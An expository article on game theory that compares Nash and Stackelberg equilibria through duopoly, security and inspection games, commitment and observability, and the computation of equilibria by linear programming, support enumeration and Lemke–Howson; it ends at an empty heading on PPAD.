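# Stackelberg and Nash equilibria: choosing between them, computing them and checking them

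## Choosing at the same time and moving first

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Its best-known solution, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Named after the mathematician John Nash, it suits players who choose at the same time, or at least without seeing one another's choices. The Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), suits games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and another, the follower, observes the commitment before responding. A firm that fixes its output before a rival enters the market is a leader, and so is a security service whose guard routine an attacker can watch.

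The two equilibria can give different answers from identical payoffs, and finding them can take very different amounts of computation.

### Payoff tables and strategies

The simplest way to write down a two-player game is a payoff table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. The table below comes from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*.

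| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the row player picks Up and the column player picks Right, the row player gets 3 and the column player gets nothing.

A player can choose a single action, called a pure strategy, or randomise using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the actions. When players randomise, each cares about their expected payoff, the average over all cells weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the row player chooses Up with probability 0.5 and the column player independently chooses Left with probability 0.25. The four cells, read left to right and top to bottom, have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375. The row player's expected payoff is 0.125·1 + 0.375·3 + 0.125·0 + 0.375·2 = 2, and the column player's, calculated with the same weights, is 0.5. In general, if the row player puts probability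 $x_i$ on row $i$, the column player puts $y_j$ on column $j$, and the row player's payoff in that cell is $a_{ij}$, the row player's expected payoff is $\sum_{i,j} x_i y_j a_{ij}$.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. With the opponent's probabilities held fixed, the formula above is linear in the player's own probabilities, so some pure action always does as well as any mixture (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). A mixture is a best response only when every action it plays with positive probability is also a best response.

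### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In Conitzer's table, the row player does better with Up than with Down whichever column the other player chooses (1 against 0 in Left, 3 against 2 in Right), so the row player plays Up. Against Up, the column player prefers Left. Up and Left is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

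Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whichever sides they show, one player would gain by switching. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can do better than break even on average, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

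Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. The proof gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium, so it leaves open how much computation that takes.

Nash also pointed out that different equilibria of the same game may pay the players differently. Garrido-Merchán works through the standard example, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the football, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their preferred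 event with probability 2/3. Each then has an expected payoff of only 2/3, because they end up in different places with probability 5/9. So if we know only that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, we know rather little about how well they are doing.

### Moving first

Von Stackelberg's book on market structure was published in German in 1934 and in English, as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, in 2011. It discusses duopoly, a market with two sellers, at length, including earlier work by the French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot.

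Two firms sell the same good. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. A firm that makes $x$ units while its rival makes $q$ earns $x(12 - x - q)$, so its best response, the output that earns it the most, is $x = (12 - q)/2$. If both firms choose at the same time, each must be playing its best response in equilibrium, which happens only when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

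Now let one firm commit first. It knows that the other will answer an output of $x$ with $(12 - x)/2$, so it can work out the price that will result, which also comes to $(12 - x)/2$. Its profit is $x(12 - x)/2$, largest at $x = 6$. The follower makes 3, the price drops to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa, *Algorithmic game theory* (2025), give the general formulas, from which the whole comparison follows:

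| | Outputs | Price | Profits | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Two firms, simultaneous choice | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Leader and follower | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 27 |

The leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7. Customers gain the most, because the firms together sell more at a lower price.

This outcome depends on the leader being committed to its output. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting back from 6 to 4.5. So 6 and 3 is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and a follower who suspects the leader of planning to cut back has no reason to stop at 3. A mere announcement meets neither of the two requirements Conitzer states for a leader-follower model, which are that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving.

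The Stackelberg outcome is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which the follower's strategy is a complete plan with a reply to every output the leader might choose. That game also has other Nash equilibria. Suppose the follower plans to make 4 units whatever the leader does. The leader's best response is 4, and neither firm gains by switching. But the follower's plan is an empty threat, because if the leader made 6 units, the follower would earn 9 by making 3 units and only 8 by making 4. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every reply is optimal at the point where the player would have to make it, even if play never reaches that point. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in praise of the English translation that von Stackelberg's model anticipated this concept by many years.

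### Committing to a mixture

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. The follower then knows the probabilities but not which action the leader will draw. For example, an attacker may know that guards check a gate on half of all nights but not know which nights.

Committing to a mixed strategy can give the leader more than any pure commitment. In Conitzer's table, with the row player as leader, the leader gets 1 either without commitment or by committing to Up. Committing to Down makes Right the follower's better reply, and the leader gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower gets 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so still picks Right, and the leader expects 0.49·3 + 0.51·2 = 2.49. For any probability $p$ below one half on Up, the follower picks Right and the leader expects $2 + p$, so the leader wants $p$ as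 close to one half as possible.

At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, but the leader gets 2.5 from Right and 0.5 from Left. The leader's payoff when the follower plays a best response is therefore not a single number, so a definition that uses it needs a rule for breaking ties. There are two standard rules.

- A **strong Stackelberg equilibrium** breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises $\max_{y \in BR(x)} u_1(x, y)$, where $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to $x$ and $u_1$ is the leader's expected payoff.
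- A **weak Stackelberg equilibrium** breaks ties against the leader, who maximises $\min_{y \in BR(x)} u_1(x, y)$ instead.

Under the strong rule the answer in Conitzer's table is an even mixture, worth 2.5. Under the weak rule there is no answer. A probability of 0.49 is worth 2.49, 0.499 is worth 2.499, and so on upwards, but at one half the payoff collapses to 0.5, so every commitment has a better one just beyond it. The strong version always exists in finite games. (The Pisa notes give the general condition, which is that the strategy sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs continuous.)

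The optimistic assumption that an indifferent follower will break ties in the leader's favor is nearly harmless in this table, because the leader can move its probability slightly away from one half and make the follower strictly prefer Right. In other games a small shift is not enough, and the choice of tie-breaking rule changes the payoff the leader can expect.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that leading does not hurt a player who can commit to a mixed strategy, in the sense that in finite two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The leader must be free to mix, because in matching pennies a leader who has to commit to heads or tails loses every time, while one who commits to an even mixture breaks even. The follower may end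 up worse off than under simultaneous choice, as the second firm did. In Conitzer's table the follower's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these distinctions disappear. The follower's best response is whatever hurts the leader most, and a tie for the follower is also a tie for the leader. Conitzer shows that a player's best mixed commitments are then the same as their Nash equilibrium strategies, which follows from the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. It therefore doesn't matter who moves first, provided the leader can mix and the follower sees only the probabilities.

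### What a solution costs

Computer scientists usually measure the difficulty of a problem by its running time, and in particular by how that time grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the payoff table, which has $n^2$ cells when two players have $n$ actions each. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, and in exponential time if the input size appears in the exponent. At 100 actions, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a computer finishes almost at once, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

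Searching a grid of mixtures for a good commitment becomes impractical as the leader's number of actions grows. If probabilities are restricted to whole percentages, a leader with two actions has 101 mixtures to try, one with five actions has about 4.6 million, and one with ten has about 4.3 trillion. The search would still miss any optimum that falls between the grid points.

Linear programs offer a way round. A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear quantity (a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number) under constraints that are linear too. The classic example in game theory is the mixed strategy that guarantees a player the most in a zero-sum game. The variables are the player's probabilities $x_i$ and a guaranteed payoff $v$:

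$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \text{ for every column } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

Each constraint of the first kind limits $v$ to what the player would get if the opponent chose column $j$. In matching pennies, with probability $x$ on heads, the constraints are $v \le 2x - 1$ and $v \le 1 - 2x$. The largest $v$ that satisfies both is 0, at $x = 1/2$. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve any linear program in polynomial time, so a problem is tractable if it can be written as a linear program of reasonable size.

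For other problems, nobody has found a fast method, and computer scientists have only evidence that none exists. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so NP-hardness doesn't prove that no fast method exists, but most researchers stop looking for an efficient general method once they know a problem is NP-hard. Some natural questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard, and Conitzer gives the example of whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a particular action gets positive probability.

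For two players and a payoff table written out in full, a computer can find the leader's best mixed commitment in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of every such table, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because the problem is among the hardest in the class PPAD. If the game is zero-sum, however, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding a good commitment can also become hard when there are more players. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* cites work on a leader facing two followers who settle on a Nash equilibrium between themselves. According to that work, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a commitment within even a polynomial factor of the best, unless P = NP.

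## Deciding whether an interaction has a leader

An interaction has a leader if one side can bind itself to a strategy, the other side can see that strategy, and the other side still has a choice to make after seeing it. If any of these conditions clearly fails, the two sides are in effect choosing at the same time, even if one acts months before the other, and the Nash equilibrium is the natural solution. Often the conditions hold only in part, and these cases cause most of the difficulty.

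### Binding, seeing and replying

Binding matters because the leader would usually like to break a worthwhile commitment later. In Conitzer's two-by-two table, a standard example that *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) also uses, the leader's best commitment is an even mixture, which gives the leader 2.5 because the follower answers with Right. But once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather play Up for certain and get 3. If nothing prevents that, the follower should expect Up and choose Left, and the players end up at the Nash equilibrium with 1 each.

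A player needs more than a stated intention to be a leader. A contract with penalties might be enough, as might a factory that is expensive to resize, a guard rota that a computer draws up and the guards have to follow, or an AI model whose fixed weights its developer has released and cannot recall.

Sometimes a player can bind itself only partly, for example by ruling out some of its actions while keeping a choice among the rest. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) show in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* that if the available commitments divide the leader's actions into non-overlapping intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its payoff under simultaneous choice and its payoff as a full Stackelberg leader. Other sets of available commitments can leave the leader with less than its worst payoff under simultaneous choice.

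Both sides may also be able to commit. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, a firm that leads makes 6 units. If both firms think they are the leader and commit to 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, discuss a related problem that Jackson and Wilkie found, in which players can promise one another payments that depend on the outcome before they act. Even if the original game has an efficient equilibrium, simultaneous and unlimited promises can lead to inefficient ones, because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favor.

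If only one side can bind itself, the next thing to settle is what the other side sees. In the standard game the answer changes both players' payoffs:

| What the follower sees before replying | Leader's best strategy | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up | 1 | 1 |
| The action the leader has drawn | Down | 2 | 1 |
| The probabilities, but not the draw | Half Up, half Down | 2.5 | 0.5 |

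The leader gains nothing by mixing if the follower sees which action was drawn. The follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, so an even mixture would be worth only 1.5 to the leader, less than always playing Down. An attacker who has watched a building for months may know how often guards check each door, while one with an accomplice inside may know which door they are checking tonight, so these two cases are different games.

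Letchford's lecture slides, *LP and IP in Game theory*, give a patrol version of the standard game, in which an officer chooses which of two buildings to guard and a vandal chooses which to attack. The officer gets 2 in the only Nash equilibrium, 3 by committing to always guard the left building, and very nearly 3.5 by committing to choose at random with the left building very slightly more likely.

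The follower must also still be able to choose its action after learning the leader's commitment. A vandal who has to pick a building before the officer publishes the patrol probabilities is in effect moving simultaneously, and so is a firm that ordered its machinery before learning how much capacity its rival had built. Which side leads also matters. If the column player leads in the standard game, the row player answers every commitment with Up, because Up always pays more than Down. The column player's best commitment is then Left, which pays 1, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

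### Why a leader who can mix does not lose

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that commitment does not hurt has a short proof when ties go the leader's way. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, with $x^*$ the leader's strategy and $y^*$ the follower's. The leader's payoff there is an average over the follower's actions,

$$u_1(x^*, y^*) = \sum_j y^*_j \, u_1(x^*, j).$$

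The leader's Nash payoff $u_1(x^*, y^*)$ is an average over the actions the follower plays with positive probability, so at least one of those actions, $j$, satisfies $u_1(x^*, j) \ge u_1(x^*, y^*)$. Since $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, so is $j$. If the leader commits to $x^*$, then under the strong tie-breaking rule the follower picks the best response that the leader likes most, which is at least as good for the leader as $j$. Committing to $x^*$ therefore gives the leader at least the Nash payoff, and the best commitment gives at least as much as $x^*$.

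Von Stengel and Zamir also compare leading with a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. Much the same argument shows that the leader can do at least as well by committing. Each action the mediator sometimes recommends to the follower has a corresponding mixture of the leader's actions, which is what the follower should expect on hearing that recommendation. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average over these recommendations, so the leader can commit to the mixture that goes with the best of them. Conitzer and Korzhyk get the same result from linear programming. The best correlated equilibrium for the leader maximises the leader's payoff subject to both players being willing to obey. A committed leader doesn't need to be willing, so the leader's constraints drop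 out, and removing constraints cannot lower a maximum.

Whether a leader does at least as well by committing as in every Nash equilibrium can depend on how the follower breaks ties. Suppose the leader has only one action and the follower is indifferent between two replies, one giving the leader a payoff of 1 and the other 0. The leader gets 1 in some Nash equilibrium, but gets 0 from commitment if the follower breaks the tie against the leader.

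The leader must also be able to mix. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to heads with probability $p$ gets $-|2p-1|$, because the follower will choose whichever side is less likely to match. With the 60–40 split in Letchford's slides, the leader loses 0.2 per round on average. The proof fails if the leader has to commit to a single side, because $x^*$ is an even mixture. In games where the leader plays a single action at some Nash equilibrium, the proof still works without mixing, and the best pure commitment gives the leader at least its payoff at that equilibrium.

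### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the follower's best response minimizes the leader's payoff, so committing to $x$ gives the leader $\min_j u_1(x, j)$. Let $v$ be the largest value this can take, and let $\hat{x}$ be a commitment that achieves it. At any Nash equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, the follower is playing a best response, so the leader's payoff is $\min_j u_1(x^*, j)$, which is at most $v$. The leader is also playing a best response, so the payoff is at least $u_1(\hat{x}, y^*)$, which is at least $v$. The leader therefore gets exactly $v$, and $x^*$ is itself a best commitment.

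The converse also holds. The commitment $\hat{x}$ also yields exactly $v$ against $y^*$, so neither player can gain by deviating from $(\hat{x}, y^*)$, and $\hat{x}$ is a Nash equilibrium strategy. A player in a zero-sum game therefore doesn't need to determine who leads, provided the leader can mix and nobody sees the draw.

In security games, a defender spreads limited guards over several targets and an attacker chooses what to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows that in a large class of these games, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. A defender in such a game can play a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. This result does not hold for all security games.

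### How much leading is worth, and to whom

Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, studied how much a leader gains by committing to a pure strategy, how much by committing to a mixed one, and how much better the mixed commitment is than the pure one. None of these has an upper limit in general. If the 3 and 2 in the standard game become 1,001 and 1,000, Up still beats Down, so the leader still gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium, but gets 1,000 by committing to Down and 1,000.5 by committing to the even mixture. In a version of matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the leader gets 0 from a pure commitment and one half from an even mixture, so the ratio of mixed to pure is infinite.

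The follower can lose, as the second firm in the duopoly does, but it can also gain. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, a doctoral thesis, has an example in which both players do better:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Down** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader mixes evenly between Up and Down and the follower mixes evenly between Left and Right. The leader gets 0.5 and the follower 8.5. A leader who can commit plays Up with probability 8/9, the lowest probability that makes Far left a best response. The leader then gets about 9.1 and the follower about 8.9. Without commitment, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because the leader prefers Down against Far left, and the follower prefers Far right against Down.

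### When the follower sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a leader who commits to a single action loses the first mover's advantage if the follower observes that action with even slight noise. In the standard game, suppose the follower gets a signal that reports the leader's action correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader always plays Down. The follower, expecting Down, would treat any report of Up as an error and play Right regardless. The leader could then switch to Up and collect 3 instead of 2. So no such equilibrium exists for any nonzero $\varepsilon$, however small. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays Up and the follower ignores the signal and plays Left.

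This result is strange because it means that a signal that errs once in a million times has the same effect as no signal. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies, and that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

In the standard game, the leader plays Down with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and Up with probability $\varepsilon$. A report of Up is then equally likely to be true (the leader played Up and the signal was right) or false (the leader played Down and the signal was wrong), since both have probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The follower is therefore indifferent after such a report and can play Right with probability

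$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon},$$

which is exactly what makes the leader indifferent between Up and Down. After a report of Down, the follower always plays Right. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give this formula for a game with different numbers and the same structure. The leader's payoff is about 1.99 when the signal errs 1% of the time and 1.875 when it errs 10% of the time, so most of the advantage survives.

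In another mixed equilibrium, the leader plays Down with probability $\varepsilon$, for a payoff just above 1. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) uses the game theory software Gambit to list every equilibrium for Bagwell's payoffs. When the signal is 99% accurate there are three, one pure and two mixed. The one with a high chance of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

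Of the three equilibria, the selection theory in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Huck and Müller ran an experiment on economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three noise levels, playing five rounds against a new opponent each time. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, 7 chose it in the first round and 14 in the last. Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that none would, while the mixed equilibrium predicts about 18 with 10% noise, and the students were moving towards that number. With no noise, only 14 of 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the last round, which Huck and Müller attribute largely to boredom. The groups were small, but the results give little support to the idea that slight noise wipes out a leader's advantage.

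*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, in games with several leaders and followers, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is the limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise shrinks. The result requires generic payoffs, roughly those without exact coincidences.

The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, including the Stackelberg duopoly, even a small observation cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the move at all. In the duopoly, this happens because the leader's expected profit has a single peak however often the follower looks, so the leader has one best output. The follower can work out that output in advance and has no reason to pay to see it.

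The standard game avoids this problem because the leader can mix. If looking costs the follower 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 90% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. The follower gets 0.9 either way, and the leader gets 2, the full value of a pure commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, similarly found that a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can pay for a more precise signal.

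### When the leader doesn't know who is watching

A leader may not know whether the follower can see its strategy. Security agencies that use Stackelberg strategies usually reason that attackers can work out the patrol probabilities by watching over time, but Korzhyk points out that this is open to dispute. *Solving stackelberg games with uncertain observability* includes this uncertainty in the game. With probability $q$ the follower sees the leader's mixed strategy before responding, and with probability $1-q$ it sees nothing. The leader must choose its strategy without knowing which case holds.

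In the standard game, switching from an even mixture to Up raises the leader's payoff by half a point if the follower's reply stays the same. If the follower is watching, the switch also changes the reply from Right to Left, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2. Under this model, the leader should therefore commit to the even mixture if $2q > 1/2$, that is, if the probability $q$ that the follower is watching is greater than 1/4. Below that, the leader should play Up.

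Korzhyk's four-column game is more complicated. Suppose the follower sees the leader's mixture with probability 0.99, and the leader always commits to playing Up with probability 8/9. A follower who can't see the mixture will expect it and play Far left. The leader then does slightly better by committing to Up with probability 1/9 instead. A follower who sees this will play Far right, which is worth the same 9.1 to the leader, and one who can't will still play Far left, against which Down is better for the leader than Up. Always committing to 1/9 fails for the same reason. In the only equilibrium, the leader chooses each mixture with probability 1/2, and a follower who can't see the choice plays Left or Right with equal probability.

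Overall the leader plays Up half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. But replacing the plan with a single even mixture would cut the leader's payoff from about 9 to 0.5, because a follower who observed that mixture would reply with Left or Right.

Korzhyk's algorithm for these games starts with a few of the leader's possible mixtures and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to them. It then computes the leader's best mixture against the follower's equilibrium strategy, adds it to the list and repeats until the new mixture no longer improves the leader's payoff. The algorithm always stops after finitely many rounds, and in Korzhyk's experiments it needed very few mixtures.

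### What the wrong concept costs

A leader who solves for a Nash equilibrium gives up the gains from commitment. If a player wrongly acts as the leader, it can end up below its Nash payoff. In the duopoly, a firm that makes 6 units earns 12 instead of 16 if its rival doesn't know this and makes the simultaneous-choice output of 4. In the standard game, a player who mixes evenly earns 0.5 instead of 1 if the follower can't see the mixture and expects Up.

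Treating an opponent as purely hostile is another common mistake. In a game from Letchford, Up gives the row player 0 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down gives 1 against Left and 2 against Right. A row player who assumes the worst picks Down. But the column player gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, so will always choose Right, and the row player should pick Up to get 3 instead of 2.

Even when an interaction has a leader, the exact Stackelberg solution can be fragile, because it often leaves the follower indifferent between replies. In the standard game, if the leader plays Up and Down with equal probability, a follower who slightly overestimates the chance of Up will reply with Left, and the leader's payoff drops from 2.5 to 0.5. Playing Up with probability 0.45 lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.05 and protects against errors of almost five percentage points. *Risk-Averse Strategies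 for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that earlier security strategies perform poorly when guards don't carry out the planned mixture exactly or attackers observe it with errors, and presents an algorithm, RECON, that allows for both.

Human followers don't always play best responses either. Pita et al. (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games under four levels of observability. Strategies that allowed for such deviations and for anchoring (people's tendency to stick too close to an initial guess) earned the leader significantly more than existing methods did.

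## Finding an exact Nash equilibrium

How hard it is to find an exact equilibrium depends mostly on how many players there are and whether their interests are directly opposed. If there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, solving a single linear program is enough.

### Zero-sum games

The linear program given earlier finds the mixture that guarantees the row player the most. The column player has a matching program, which finds the mixture $y$ that holds the row player to the lowest payoff $w$:

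$$\text{minimise } w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \ge \sum_j a_{ij} y_j \text{ for every row } i, \quad \sum_j y_j = 1, \quad y_j \ge 0.$$

Suppose the row player in matching pennies wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. If they show heads with probability $x$, they win $3x - 1$ on average against heads and $1 - 2x$ against tails. The most they can guarantee is 1/5, by choosing $x = 2/5$, because any other $x$ makes one of these payoffs smaller than 1/5. If the column player also shows heads with probability 2/5, the row player wins 1/5 on average whatever they do. Neither player can then gain by switching, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium.

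The two programs always have the same optimal value because they are duals of each other. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) uses this fact to prove the minimax theorem. In practice, solving one program is enough, since standard solvers also return the dual solution. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, as the previous section showed, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds.

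None of this extends to three-player zero-sum games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one in a general two-player game.

### Guessing which actions are used

In a Nash equilibrium, each action is either unused or a best response. In a game that isn't zero-sum, we can't write the problem as one linear program because of this either/or condition. But if we knew which actions each player uses (the *support* of their strategy), the condition would become linear equations and inequalities. Support enumeration guesses the supports, solves for the probabilities, and tries another guess if there is no solution.

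In an inspection game, the leader decides whether to audit, and the follower decides whether to comply with a rule or violate it. For now, the two choose at the same time. The names "leader" and "follower" matter only once the leader can commit.

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **No audit** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |

The leader loses 1 for an audit, 1 more for a violation it catches, and 5 for a violation it misses. The follower gains 1 from a violation that goes uncaught and loses 2 if caught.

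No pair of single actions is an equilibrium. If the leader audits, the follower complies, and the leader then prefers not to audit. If the leader doesn't audit, the follower violates, and the leader then prefers to audit. An equilibrium also can't have one player using a single action while the other mixes, because each action has a unique best response. The only remaining possibility is that both players mix over both actions.

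Let $p$ be the probability of an audit and $q$ the probability of a violation. The follower is willing to mix only if complying and violating pay the same, so

$$0 = -2p + (1-p), \quad \text{which gives } p = 1/3.$$

The leader is willing to mix only if auditing and not auditing pay the same, so

$$-(1-q) - 2q = -5q, \quad \text{which gives } q = 1/4.$$

The leader gets −1.25 and the follower gets 0.

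Each player's equilibrium probability comes from the *other* player's payoffs, so a heavier penalty for violations reduces audits but does not change how often the follower violates. Suppose we double the penalty for a caught violation from 2 to 4. The follower's equation becomes $0 = -4p + (1-p)$, so the leader audits with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3. The follower still violates with probability 1/4, and the leader's expected payoff is still −1.25.

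Larger games work the same way. For each pair of guessed supports, we solve one linear program to look for follower probabilities that make all the leader's used actions equally good and no unused action better, and another with the roles reversed. As Roughgarden points out, it follows that a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are rational and can be written without an enormous number of digits.

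The number of possible guesses grows quickly with the number of actions. A player with $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, so there are 9 pairs of supports in the inspection game, about a million with 10 actions each and about a trillion with 20. In games without ties, both players use the same number of actions in equilibrium, which still leaves about 138 billion pairs at 20 actions. It makes sense to try small supports first, but there are arbitrarily large games, built like rock-paper-scissors, in which every equilibrium uses every action.

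*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that finding just the support of some equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself, because the probabilities are easy to compute once we know the support.

### Following a path

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published a method that avoids blind guessing. It suspends the either/or condition for one chosen action, keeps it for all the others, and moves from one pair of strategies to the next until the suspended condition holds again. The method works as follows in the inspection game when the condition is suspended for Audit.

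1. The leader audits for certain, and the follower's best response is to comply.
2. Against a follower who complies, the leader's best response is No audit. Audit is now in use without being a best response, which is the one violation the method allows.
3. The leader shifts probability from Audit to No audit. Complying remains the follower's best response until the probability of an audit has fallen to 1/3, when violating becomes equally good.
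4. The follower shifts probability from complying to violating. When the probability of a violation reaches 1/4, Audit becomes as good for the leader as No audit. Every action in use is now a best response, so the method stops.

To see why the method always stops, think of each pair of strategies where it changes direction as a point. If the game has no ties, each point along the way has exactly one way forward and one way back, so the path can't branch or run into itself. There are finitely many points, so the path has to end, and it can end only where the suspended condition holds, at an equilibrium. (With ties, the method needs a rule for breaking them.)

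The same reasoning shows that the number of equilibria is odd. For a given suspended action, the points form separate paths and closed loops. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One of these ends is the artificial starting point, where no player has chosen an action yet, and the rest are the equilibria. Each path also has a direction, from an end with a minus sign to an end with a plus sign, and *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) relies on this fact.

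Lemke–Howson resembles the simplex method for linear programs, which moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible solutions. According to Roughgarden, there are games on which Lemke–Howson takes a number of steps exponential in the size of the game, as the simplex method does on some linear programs. Other algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium.

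### Why NP-hardness is the wrong notion

It is very unlikely that anyone can explain this failure in the usual way, by proving that the problem is NP-hard. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou credit the reason to Nimrod Megiddo.

SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Suppose that finding a Nash equilibrium were NP-hard, in the sense that we could turn any formula into a game and read off from any equilibrium of the game whether the formula is satisfiable. The game always has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, so for an unsatisfiable formula, any equilibrium would be a short proof of unsatisfiability that anybody could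 check quickly. NP would then equal co-NP, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The argument depends on a solution always existing, so it doesn't apply if we ask for an equilibrium with some extra property. For example, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that uses a particular action, as mentioned earlier, or one that gives the players the highest total payoff. Problems that always have a solution need their own complexity classes, based on why a solution exists. A Nash equilibrium exists because a path with one end must have another, which is also the idea behind Lemke–Howson.

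### End-of-a-Line and PPAD

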